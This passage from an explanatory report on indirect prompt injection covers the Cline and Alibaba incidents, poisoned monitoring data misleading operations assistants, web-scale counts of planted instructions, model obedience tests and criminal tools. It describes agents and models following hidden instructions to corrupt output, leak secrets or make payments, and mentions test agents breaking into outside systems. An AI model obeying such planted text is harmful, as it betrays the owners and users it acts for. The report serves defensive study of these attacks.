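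The explanation does not fully account for the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to bring the text back. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but this is unconfirmed. Cornelißen says that the security researcher James Kettle had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a different target, in a private programme that pays researchers for finding flaws. Nobody has confirmed a link between the two incidents. Alibaba has published no security notice and has not confirmed that the change is complete.

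There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer sent nothing and never contacted the address in the text, and Alibaba has not said whether it received data from anyone else. The case therefore shows that a large company tried to instruct its customers' agents, but not how many agents would have obeyed.

Alibaba's motive was apparently defensive, but the text was still an injection because the customer had not authorised its instructions. A customer who asks a cloud provider for a list of machines is asking only for that information, so the reply has no authority to send the agent through the customer's own settings. Alibaba also had a more open way to recognise agents. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes a setting that labels each request as coming from an agent, so that the company can tell agents' calls from manual ones. Someone abusing the service would leave the setting off,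 which may be why Alibaba wanted another method.

As in the GitHub case, limiting the agent to approved websites would not have helped. The text told the agent to send its answers to an address on Alibaba's domain, which an Alibaba Cloud customer would naturally approve.

### The Cline incident

An incident at Cline, which makes a programming agent, shows what can happen when an agent can reach credentials. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline set up an agent running Claude in December 2025 to sort issues filed on its public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

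The agent could read the code and edit issues, but could not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with another automated process that built Cline's releases and held the credentials for publishing them. An attacker who planted text in an issue could therefore get from the sorting agent to the release process and its credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until 39 days later, when Khan published his report on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable process within half an hour. Staff also began replacing the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry from which developers install Cline's command-line program. The management page they used to check their work showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked.

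On 17 February somebody used it to publish a new version of the program that also installed the personal agent OpenClaw, which users had not asked for. The version stayed available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages.

Cline compared the files and found no other change. It calls the harm low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and no user data was taken. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* stresses that users had received, without consenting, an agent with full access to their systems. Both descriptions are accurate, and the attacker could just as easily have added something destructive. Willison (2026) expressed relief that the attacker had gone no further and criticised Cline for not handling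 the report promptly.

Cline attributes the exposure to the sorting agent, but its account does not describe the moment of the theft. Some evidence suggests that somebody was testing the flaw before Khan made it public. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline drawn partly from public archives, lists a series of test issues that the suspected attacker opened and closed on 31 January. Khan apparently did not create them, since he says in a statement excerpted in the AI Incident Database that he tested the flaw on a copy of the repository. If the issues were an attacker's tests of the flaw, not disclosing it had not prevented an attacker from finding it.

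This is direct evidence of a slow response, though only by one company. The repair took minutes once somebody started on it. Cline has since begun setting up a formal process, with deadlines, for handling reports. The incident also shows why credentials need separate attention. Cline ended the prompt injection problem on 9 February by removing the sorting agent, but the key kept working for another eight days. Cline now publishes without long-lived npm keys and checks that cancelled credentials have stopped working. It concluded that an agent with such powers and untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

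An agent that can reach a secret won't necessarily reveal it. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had standing instructions not to reveal the file or run commands from emails.

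The result is encouraging for a model that no longer leads the field. But Irarrázaval had also told the assistant not to reply to emails, so participants usually got no answer to learn from. The number of hostile messages also alerted the assistant, which noted in its memory after about 500 of them that it was probably part of a security exercise. An agent that sorts bug reports at Cline would instead see a single hostile message among many ordinary ones.

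### Operations assistants and monitoring data

An operations assistant is an agent that helps keep computer systems running. When something fails, it reads the monitoring data, looks for the cause, and either suggests a repair to an engineer or carries it out. The monitoring data consists of logs (records of events such as errors), measurements such as requests per minute, and traces that follow a request through the system. The assistant may also read alerts and support tickets.

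Outsiders write some of this material, even though it looks internal. Customers write support tickets, for example. When a visitor's input causes an error on a website, the software typically records the input along with the error, as *LogJack* (2026) points out. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that visitors also choose the names of the files they request and the label by which their browser identifies itself. Logs are supposed to preserve such text exactly, because investigators may need it, so any person or agent who reads the log also reads what a stranger wrote. Decoy systems, which defenders set up to attract and study intruders, make this worse, because an intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender, or a defender's agent, to read the result.

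Some people already write text aimed at AI systems that review code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* describes a script that a user put on the company's platform, where automated systems, including language models, check code for abuse. The script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI in several languages.

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an outsider could mislead an operations assistant through its monitoring data. The attacker could use only the target's public website or similar interfaces and didn't know which model or agent the target ran. The planted text gave a plausible but false explanation of a fault and proposed a repair that would weaken the system. As with the false data that Choi and colleagues studied, the assistant goes on trying to do what its owner wants.

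Assistants running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 accepted such explanations and chose harmful repairs. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, gives the example of replacing an installed program with an older version that has a known security flaw, which an intruder could then use to break in. The attacks also got past filters from Microsoft and Meta meant to detect planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues designed the false repairs to look like common, valid ones, so they might also deceive an engineer who has to approve them.

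Both models are old, and a current one might be harder to deceive. But an assistant still can't tell from a log entry alone whether the explanation in it is true. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that agents in charge of infrastructure raise the stakes.

The same researchers built a defence that removes outsiders' text from monitoring data before the assistants read it. This is easier than filtering email, because log entries have a known structure and the user's exact words seldom matter for a diagnosis. The defence blocked the attacks without making the assistants worse at their ordinary work.

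Sometimes the assistant needs to see the exact words. In the earlier bookshop example, the fault appeared only when a visitor typed O'Brien, and an assistant that could not see the apostrophe would have trouble explaining why. Support tickets are harder still, because their purpose is to describe the customer's problem. The owner has to rely more on limiting what the assistant can do when it reads them.

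### One assistant at four levels of access

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets online buys an AI assistant to help the engineer on call at night. An outsider gets hostile text into the error logs, and the assistant treats it as genuine evidence. The damage depends on what the company has connected to the assistant. The measures below all apply the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs.

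When the assistant has no system details, it sees alerts and log entries with the machine names removed and writes a short summary for the engineer. At worst, it describes a break-in as a harmless glitch, and the engineer goes back to sleep, leaving the intruder undisturbed until morning. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies this situation, in which the model has no tools but a misleading summary can still delay the response. The company should let the assistant add notes to an alert but not close it or lower its priority. Serious alerts should ring the engineer's phone regardless of the summary.

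The company now gives the assistant an inventory, but no access to the infrastructure itself, so that it can say which machine has failed, what it runs and who looks after it. The worst outcome is that the inventory reaches the outsider, who uses it weeks later in an attack that nobody connects with the assistant. This can happen only if the assistant has a way to send data out, such as drafting replies to customers' tickets. The company can limit the risk by having a separate assistant write those replies and letting the on-call assistant look up only the service that has failed.

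To find causes faster, the assistant gets a read-only login to databases and configuration files. It could then expose the records of everyone who has bought a ticket. It could also expose the login itself, which the outsider could then use directly. Read-only access may be less safe than it sounds, because configuration files sometimes contain passwords that permit changes. Cline's agent also had only read access to the code.

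The login should therefore cover only the failing service, exclude customers' records and stored passwords, and expire when the incident is over. A separate program can hold the login and run the assistant's queries, so the login never enters the model's context and planted text can't make the model repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum describes permissions that last for only one task as promising, but still lists them among open research problems. Such permissions are poorly suited to jobs that recur every day, and an assistant on call can't always tell in advance what it will need to read.

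**Power to change systems.** Finally, the company lets the assistant make repairs itself. A false explanation in the logs can now lead it to install a vulnerable program or open the network to the intruder. If the assistant also controls the backups, in the worst case the company loses both the live data and the copies, and might never recover.

The assistant should be limited to a short list of actions that engineers can easily reverse, such as restarting a service or returning to the last version they approved. It should have no access to the backups. Any other change should wait for the engineer's approval, and the Frontier Model Forum also recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Approval helps only if the engineer checks the supposed cause of the outage against something an outsider could not have written, such as the company's own list of recent changes, and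 this takes time while the outage continues.

### Whether keeping details secret is any defence

Many security specialists would object that the second level hardly matters, because a secure system should survive the disclosure of its design. On this view, the owner should worry about permissions rather than who knows the machine names. In cryptography, a version of this rule called Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

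The objection is strong. A network's layout is hard to keep secret because former employees and contractors know it, and the attack that Pasquini and colleagues built started without that knowledge. If an intruder can take over a network just by learning a server's name, the flaw is in the network. Designers of defences also avoid relying on secrecy. Kashyap and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how Argus works and knows its policy, including which files it treats as sensitive and which actions it permits. An owner who hides machine names but leaves an agent with an administrator's password has also put effort into the wrong place.

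But a company's network is much larger and messier than a cipher, and nobody can check all of it. It will usually contain some software with a known, unpatched flaw, and details about the network help an intruder find it faster. As an invented example, suppose that one internal machine in 200 has such a flaw, and that the SOC has a 2% chance of noticing each time an intruder examines a machine. If the chances are independent, an intruder who finds the flawed machine on the hundredth try has only a 13% chance of going unnoticed. With an inventory that lists software versions, the intruder can go straight to that machine and has a 98% chance. Secrecy can therefore give defenders time to notice an attack, even though it doesn't repair the flaw.

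Permissions also do little to protect staff from deception. A forged request that mentions the right server and the right colleague can persuade an employee to use their legitimate permissions on an intruder's behalf.

The two positions are compatible in practice. The owner should design the system as if the attacker already had the inventory, and should restrict credentials and the power to make changes before deciding which details to withhold. After that, withholding details the agent doesn't need is an extra precaution that takes little effort. But an agent that can't get the details it needs, such as which machine has failed, is little help to the engineer on call.

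## Planted instructions found on the web and in real attacks

Controlled tests and demonstrations show what happens when researchers attack an agent. To learn what instructions other people plant, and why, researchers have to find real examples. The public web is the easiest place to search, because anyone can download large parts of it and look for text addressed to AI systems.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

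*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) contains the most detailed count. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on an order to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches.

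More than half of the matches were harmless, because tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases as the attacks. Two reviewers sorted the matches, handling near-identical ones in groups, and kept those that worked as an instruction to an AI system rather than describing or quoting one. That left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million addresses.

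The study's headline total of 15,387 instances is larger because it includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched these only for machines that matched their phrases, so the extra instances add variety but can't be used to estimate how common such text is.

About half of the 15,387 instances were in headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. The reviewers counted every match in a header as genuine, because there is no reason for such a phrase to be in a standard header. Somebody probably did put the text there on purpose, but a model would never see it if the agent passed along only the words on the page.

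Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job advertisements. The remaining 1.8%, on 127 pages, were in comments, forum posts and similar text. This last group is the closest to the loft enquiry in the building firm's mailbox, because in both cases a stranger writes in a space that someone else runs.

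Much of the text is copied. The researchers found 363 templates, and 54 of them account for 95% of all instances. The most common template, an instruction to the model to return random numbers, has 3,504 instances. Another appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so one operator's decision can add hundreds of pages to the count.

Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained planted text then. We can't infer from this how long such text usually lasts, because the researchers started from pages that still had it in October 2025 and would have missed any that had already lost it.

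### What the planted text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instances by apparent aim. Some have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting the AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Restricting the use of content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
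| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Google published a similar study in April 2026, and several security companies have described individual pages. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported in March. Forcepoint's researcher Sewani described ten pages in April in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, and Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* in July. All three companies sell products that detect such pages, and they mention those products in their reports. Google has a different interest, since its Gemini models read the web for users and it wants people to trust them.

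**Pranks.** Google found many pages that seemed intended to make an assistant behave oddly, for example by changing its tone. One site on Palo Alto Networks' list contained an instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Irrelevant output of this kind was the largest category in the company's data, at 28.6%.

**Blocking AI crawlers.** A crawler is a program that automatically collects web pages, often to supply an AI company with text. Some site owners forbid AI systems to use their content. Others set traps, such as a page Google found that feeds AI visitors endless text. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 instances that ask an AI visitor to include something particular in its reply, which helps a forum or sign-up form spot automated users. Alibaba Cloud gave a similar reason for the text it sent to its customers' agents. It is often hard to tell a prank from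 a defence. An order to return random numbers could be a joke, or an attempt to spoil the data of a company that copies the site without permission. Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive, though the site's owner might disagree.

**Search ranking.** Businesses also plant text to make AI assistants recommend them. Google found examples apparently written by an automated marketing tool. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 instances of text demanding positive reviews and 48 promoting job candidates. Fraudulent sites can do more harm with the same method. Zscaler found a copy of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. An assistant could then direct a user who asked where to log in to the fake site.

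**Payments.** Khodayari and colleagues have no category for payments, so this evidence comes from security companies. Palo Alto Networks describes pages written to make an agent buy a subscription, donate money, order running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Zscaler found a site posing as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Its hidden text presented buying a $3 licence as the routine way to fix an error, which might look reasonable to an agent trying to finish a programming job.

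Khodayari and colleagues found 13 instances of attempted data theft, of which nine targeted the developer's standing instructions and only four targeted other secrets. Google also found few instances, and describes the example it published as a website author's experiment. Sewani reports a page that asked AI assistants for a secret key, but it may have been a puzzle, because it also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition.

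Some pages contain instructions for an agent to delete files or databases. Google considered the examples it saw unlikely to succeed and thought most came from people running experiments or pranks. Estimates of how common they are differ greatly. Data destruction accounts for 14.2% of Palo Alto Networks' detections, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed only 157 of their instances, about 1%, as attempts to run harmful commands. Palo Alto Networks used its own monitoring data instead of a public archive and doesn't give its total number of detections.

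The companies' wording often makes the pages sound more dangerous than the evidence supports. Palo Alto Networks rates severity by what the page's author apparently wanted, because it has little information about which attempts work. It rates a hidden line asking an AI system to delete its database as "critical", however unlikely any system is to comply. Sewani treats the $5,000 request as a weapon ready for immediate use, mainly because it gives an exact amount and exact steps, which a joker could also supply.

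The companies' lists also overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both list the $5,000 request, and Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler both list the running-shoe shop. The shoe shop turned out to be part of a sustained effort to reach agents. It looked like an isolated page in March, but by July Zscaler had traced it to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site, including the one selling the $3 licence.

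Sewani argues that shared wording on unrelated sites also suggests organised tools. It may, but people also copy jokes and anti-crawler notices from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found a lot of shared wording without evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

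### Google's evidence of growth

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. It looked for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place in its document, and then had people check the results. It repeated the scan on several editions and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

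Google gives no totals, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The period is also short, and one operator can add hundreds of pages at once, as Khodayari and colleagues' data show. A rise of this size would be weak evidence of a trend if it came from a handful of sites.

Security researchers published working methods for stealing data in 2025, but by February 2026 Google had seen no significant use of them on the web. It concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale. Google expects attacks to grow in both number and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

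The scan left out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google acknowledges that people have found prompt injections on social media and plans a separate study. The omission matters because strangers can put text in front of other people on social media, as they can by email.

### Whether models obey what is out there

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different planted instructions they had found. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages the instructions came from, giving each model every page in four formats. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 trials.

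| Format of the page | Model obeyed the planted text | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the code behind the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open models followed the planted text most often, in 8.0% of plain-text trials. The two closed models, whose makers don't release them for others to run, followed it in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

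The researchers attribute the differences between formats to clues in the page's structure. HTML can show that a sentence is invisible to human readers, or that it is in a comment rather than the article, which can lead a model to ignore it. Plain text lacks these clues, so the planted sentence looks like any other.

That explanation is plausible, but two features of the experiment make the comparison less clear. HTML pages and raw responses are long, and some models failed to process them at all, so the lack of a summary doesn't show that a model resisted the instruction. Converting a page to plain text may also delete the planted instruction along with the headers and other hidden parts. If it did in some trials, the models obeyed more than 3.9% of the time when they saw the instruction.

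The closed models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their trials, but in six cases across all the models, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway. In one type of failure, the model warned the user about the page but still returned the output specified in the planted instruction.

None of these models had tools, so the worst possible result was a bad summary. The trials don't measure how often an agent would send out a file. Most of the planted text was also crude and fixed, while the controlled tests used trained attackers, which succeeded far more often.

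Zscaler came closer to testing a real loss. It built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, then gave it access to the site with the $3 licence. The test ran in an isolated environment with no real money. Four of the 26 models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four predate the current leading models. In a separate test with the fake DeBank site, no model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

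For a rough estimate of what an ordinary company faces from the open web, suppose it has 1,000 agents, each reading 100 random pages a day. If 8 in every million pages contain planted text, the agents would come across it about 290 times a year. If they obeyed it 1.6% of the time, as the models did across all of Khodayari and colleagues' trials, the company would have about five incidents a year, nearly all of them spoiled summaries.

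But agents don't read pages at random. Planted text is less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, which would lower the number. However, the operator of the fake licence site had filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly in searches for that software. One page like that could reach many more agents than thousands of pages that are rarely visited.

### From planted text to confirmed loss

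Planted instructions can cause a loss only if an agent reads them, obeys them and has the power to carry them out. Most published observations cover only the text of the instructions.

| Source | Planted text found | Agent or model that obeyed | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 instances | About 80 of 5,200 summarising trials | Not studied |
| Google | Yes, but no total given | Not tested | None reported |
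| Palo Alto Networks | Twelve cases and a fraudulent advertisement | None reported | None reported |
| Sewani (Forcepoint) | Ten pages | None reported | None reported |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | 4 of 26 models paid in an isolated test | None tied to an agent |

In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported a fraudulent page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. So many attempts are unlikely to be a prank, so they are good evidence of criminal intent. But Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an advertisement checker in use.

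Zscaler checked the cryptocurrency account named on the licence scam site. The account had received payments, but they were larger than the $3 the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of exactly $3 wouldn't have proved that an AI agent had paid, because the site showed the same offer to human visitors.

Zscaler nonetheless writes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), goes further. Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, states that the two campaigns led to financial losses, though Zscaler had reported none. The OECD warns that the catalogue doesn't represent its official views, but anyone who uses the entries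 to count incidents would include a theft that nobody has established.

The Cline incident comes closer to a complete attack chain because it ended with an altered program reaching users, but even there nobody has published a record of the agent following the planted instructions.

The web studies and company reports run only to July 2026, and none was designed to find victims. They show that people are trying to make agents send money, leak data or delete it, but they don't measure how much anyone has lost.

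### Criminal tools for sale

Criminals appear to see a market for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, monitors closed forums where criminals trade. In July 2026, its *Notes from Underground* reported that forum members were discussing the technique more often and that some were developing and advertising tools and services for it. The advertised methods included planting text in calendar invitations and combining it with malicious online advertising. Zenity's attack on the Comet browser also used a calendar invitation, so the calendar method is technically plausible.

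Tarre (2026) writes in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that these discussions have moved beyond theory and that sellers offer subscriptions. In August, Underhill (2026) also reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing such tools to target AI agents. Tarre's article relies on Proofpoint's research and Underhill's appears to as well, so the three reports are probably based on the same observations.

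An advertisement shows that a seller hopes to find buyers, not that the tool works or that anyone has used it successfully, and sellers have been known to cheat criminal buyers. Still, a subscription would let someone with little knowledge of language models attempt an attack that previously required some skill. Google had found little sign of skilled attacks on the web in February. Proofpoint's report describes a different group five months later, so the two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that any increase in skilled attacks may be recent.

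### The Spanish breach

In September 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced a case that is easy to mistake for prompt injection. According to its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, an organisation had reported a breach in which an AI agent searched for weaknesses, logged in, and then looked for flaws in an application on its own. It found one that let it alter personal data and access invoices.

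The agent belonged to the attacker. The AEPD describes it as an instrument that a third party used to link several stages of the attack. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) gives a fuller account in English and mentions neither an agent obeying planted text nor an agent owned by the victim. Headlines about a breach "involving" an AI agent could refer to an attacker's tool or to a victim's agent that followed planted instructions.

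The AEPD's information came from the affected organisation and was still awaiting analysis. The agency cautioned that one notification can't establish a statistical trend, and that the use of a particular AI model doesn't mean anyone had compromised the model or its maker. It didn't explain how the agent got a working login.

An organisation worried about a repeat of the Spanish breach should fix flaws in its applications, protect its logins and watch for unusual activity, whether or not it uses AI. Limiting what its own assistant can read and send would not have stopped this attacker. Fixing software flaws is also not enough to prevent prompt injection, since an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email may leak data from a system with no unpatched flaws.

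Markovic mentions the Spanish case alongside two disclosures from July, in which agents undergoing safety or security tests broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. These weren't prompt injections either. Counting all three as attacks on agents would produce an alarming total for 2026 but show little about how often planted text succeeds.

### What observation misses

The attacks most relevant to private data are unlikely to appear in a web archive. EchoLeak began with an email to an employee, and a public crawler can't access mailboxes, support tickets, shared folders or company chat. An attacker who wants one firm's price calculations has no reason to post instructions on the open web, where researchers and everyone else's agents can find them. The low rate of data theft that Khodayari and colleagues found therefore can't be applied to email.

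Searches for known phrases also miss text with different wording. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they could have missed instructions that were disguised, written in languages other than English, or placed inside images. A site can show planted text only to AI agents and give ordinary crawlers a page without it.

The study reports that 99% of instances directly order the model to replace its task, but the researchers had searched largely for phrases of that kind. Google and Forcepoint looked for similar phrases, so the three studies' agreement that most planted text is crude is weaker evidence than it would be if their searches were independent. All three searches would miss a forged approval or a false sender, like those that deceived models in Choi and colleagues' tests, because neither contains such a phrase.

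Victims may not notice an attack, since an assistant such as Superhuman's can leak mail while producing a normal summary. If the stolen information turned up months later in a forged invoice, the firm would probably investigate the invoice rather than the assistant.

Even when a victim discovers a theft, the report may not mention prompt injection. An investigator who finds that someone used a valid key will record a stolen credential, and one who finds that an authorised assistant shared a file may blame the employee who gave the instruction. To identify the real cause, the investigator needs a record of what the agent read just before it acted. David C advises organisations to keep such logs. Without them, a firm may never be able to tell a planted instruction from a staff mistake.

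## Surveys and interviews: what security teams believe and do

Records of attacks show little about what defenders know or have done, so researchers have to ask security staff whether they have heard of prompt injection, take it seriously and protect their agents against it. The most careful study is small, and most of the large ones come from companies that sell security products.

### Interviews with 25 SOC practitioners

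Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations centres (SOCs) at 17 organisations. They included analysts, engineers, managers, chief information security officers, and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Each participant suggested uses for language models in a SOC, drew a diagram of one of those uses, and then argued against their own design.

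The interviewer next presented five risks: false output, bias, over-reliance, performance that declines over time, and leaks of private data. The researchers had left out prompt injection because they wanted to discuss the consequences of using a model, not ways of attacking it. Participants kept bringing it up anyway, along with data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). This is better evidence of awareness than a ticked box on a questionnaire, because nobody had suggested the answer. Thurner and colleagues report that "many" participants raised such attacks, but don't count how many named prompt injection.

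Opinions on the danger varied. One analyst warned that attackers could "completely take over individual LLMs" and said there was no reliable defence yet. An engineer rated the risk high for models open to the public but lower for private ones. A red teamer cautioned that a model on a company's own servers is "still a target for attackers", and wanted SOCs to have written procedures for responding to attacks on language models.

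The engineer and the red teamer may have had different attacks in mind. Private deployment reduces direct injection because it stops strangers from typing instructions to a model. It does much less against indirect injection, because outsiders write much of the text in the logs and emails that a SOC's model reads. EchoLeak, for example, worked against an internal assistant that the attacker could not log in to.

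Another red teamer had found a misconfigured Copilot that gave access to every employee's salary. Exploiting that flaw required no planted text, but a prompt injection against the same assistant could have reached the same data.

Many participants felt pressure to adopt language models despite their concerns. One engineer, whose SOC was in the early stages of using them, called the pressure "immense" and said there was "no turning back now." Others argued that defenders had to keep pace with attackers. Thurner and colleagues worry that this pressure could lead SOCs to adopt models before adequate safeguards are in place.

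Participants also often recommended safeguards they didn't use. Almost all thought private hosting would easily reduce the risk of data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOC. Retrieval-augmented generation came up in nearly every interview as a way to reduce false output, but only one participant mentioned using it. Some proposed training a model further on their own data, but none had done so.

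These gaps are weak evidence of neglect of prompt injection, because participants proposed the measures for other problems. Retrieval can increase exposure to planted text by bringing more material into the model's context. The safeguard most relevant to injection was having a person check the model's output before anyone acted on it. Participants described this as standing practice, though a few admitted they didn't always check. One SOC manager described how people skip a review because the model has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

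The participants discussed tools for their own tasks, such as drafting incident reports, summarising threat news and sorting alerts. Their answers don't show how well their employers protect tools that other teams may run, such as a sales assistant or a programming agent. The researchers also accepted only people with experience of language models, turning away three who had none, so they were likely to find people aware of the risks. The participants' specific remarks about prompt injection drew on demonstrations and expectations, not on attacks they had dealt with at work.

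### The large surveys

Surveys reach far more people but ask simpler questions. Companies that sell security products produced or supported four of the five surveys used here: NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by Proofpoint (2026), and Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), which the research company Cybersecurity Insiders produced. NeuralTrust sells monitoring and testing for agents, and Check Point sells firewalls. Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to businesses, ran the fifth and earliest survey.

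| Survey | When | Respondents | Closest published result to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | March to May 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Attacks that used an AI application's prompt |
| NeuralTrust | August to September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | Worry about prompt injection, and use of filters against it |
| Darktrace | October to November 2025 | 1,540 security staff in 14 countries, mostly leaders | Concern about agents in general |
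| Proofpoint | January 2026 | Over 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries | Incidents involving AI in general |
| Check Point | Early 2026 | 1,042 security and IT professionals | How well web firewalls detect attacks such as prompt injection |

Check Point's respondents came from a community of more than 600,000 practitioners that Cybersecurity Insiders maintains. The report gives a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points, which is what the standard formula produces for a random sample of 1,042 people when opinion is evenly split:

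$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1042}} \approx 3.0\%$$

The formula accounts only for chance in who gets picked, not for the possibility that people who answer a survey about AI security worry about it more than colleagues who ignore the invitation. NeuralTrust does not explain how it found its respondents.

A sponsor's commercial interests may affect which questions it asks and which percentages it puts in the headline, but they don't make the answers false.

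### Concern compared with action

In each survey that asked about concern, far more respondents expressed it than reported strong protection.

| Survey | Concern or difficulty | Action |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 73% very or critically concerned about agents; 58% named prompt injection among their main worries | 29% have comprehensive controls for agents; 27% filter for prompt injection; 19% run adversarial tests |
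| Darktrace | 92% concerned about how agents affect security | 37% have a formal AI policy |
| Check Point | 83% find generative AI harder to secure than traditional applications | 77% have changed their security strategy; 17% have broadly deployed controls on what models receive and produce |
| Proofpoint | 52% not fully confident that their controls would detect a compromised AI | 63% have some AI security coverage |

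NeuralTrust's survey shows the most striking gap between concern and safeguards. According to its summary, 73% of respondents were concerned and 30% had "mature safeguards". The 30% is rounded from the 29% who answered "comprehensive" when asked about agent-specific controls. Another 46% had partial controls and 25% had none.

Even if all of the 29% of respondents with comprehensive controls were also among the 73% who were very concerned, at least 44% were very concerned and lacked such controls. How strongly this suggests inaction depends on how many of them had an agent to protect.

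NeuralTrust's figures conflict on how many organisations use AI agents. According to the summary, 72% "have implemented or are scaling AI agents". But when asked what stage they had reached, 46% said they had not started, 40% were running pilots or trials, 10% had agents fully in production, and 4% were scaling them across departments. The 44% could therefore consist entirely of organisations with no agents. That is unlikely, but NeuralTrust publishes no breakdown that would rule it out.

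The same problem affects the figures for specific defences. About 44 of the 164 organisations filtered for prompt injection, but only about 23 had agents in production, so some of the filters presumably protected pilots or ordinary chatbots. A company without an agent isn't being slow if it doesn't run adversarial tests on one.

Check Point's survey provides better evidence, because more of its respondents had agents. 64% had them in pilot or production, and 12% had given them privileged access to core systems. Only 20% reported that their application security controls protected AI agents. By the same subtraction, at least 44% of the respondents' organisations had an agent that those controls did not cover. These organisations may have protected their agents in other ways, such as by giving them very few permissions, and some pilots may have had no access to real data. Even so, 56% had no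 formal process for security testing of generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc.

In a much-quoted result from the same report, only 22% of respondents rated their current web application firewalls "mostly" or "highly" effective at detecting attacks aimed at generative AI, such as prompt injection. These firewalls inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. The question also covered WAAP, a broader product that protects the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Another 36% of respondents chose "somewhat effective" and 28% chose "not effective". The question did not apply to the remaining 14%.

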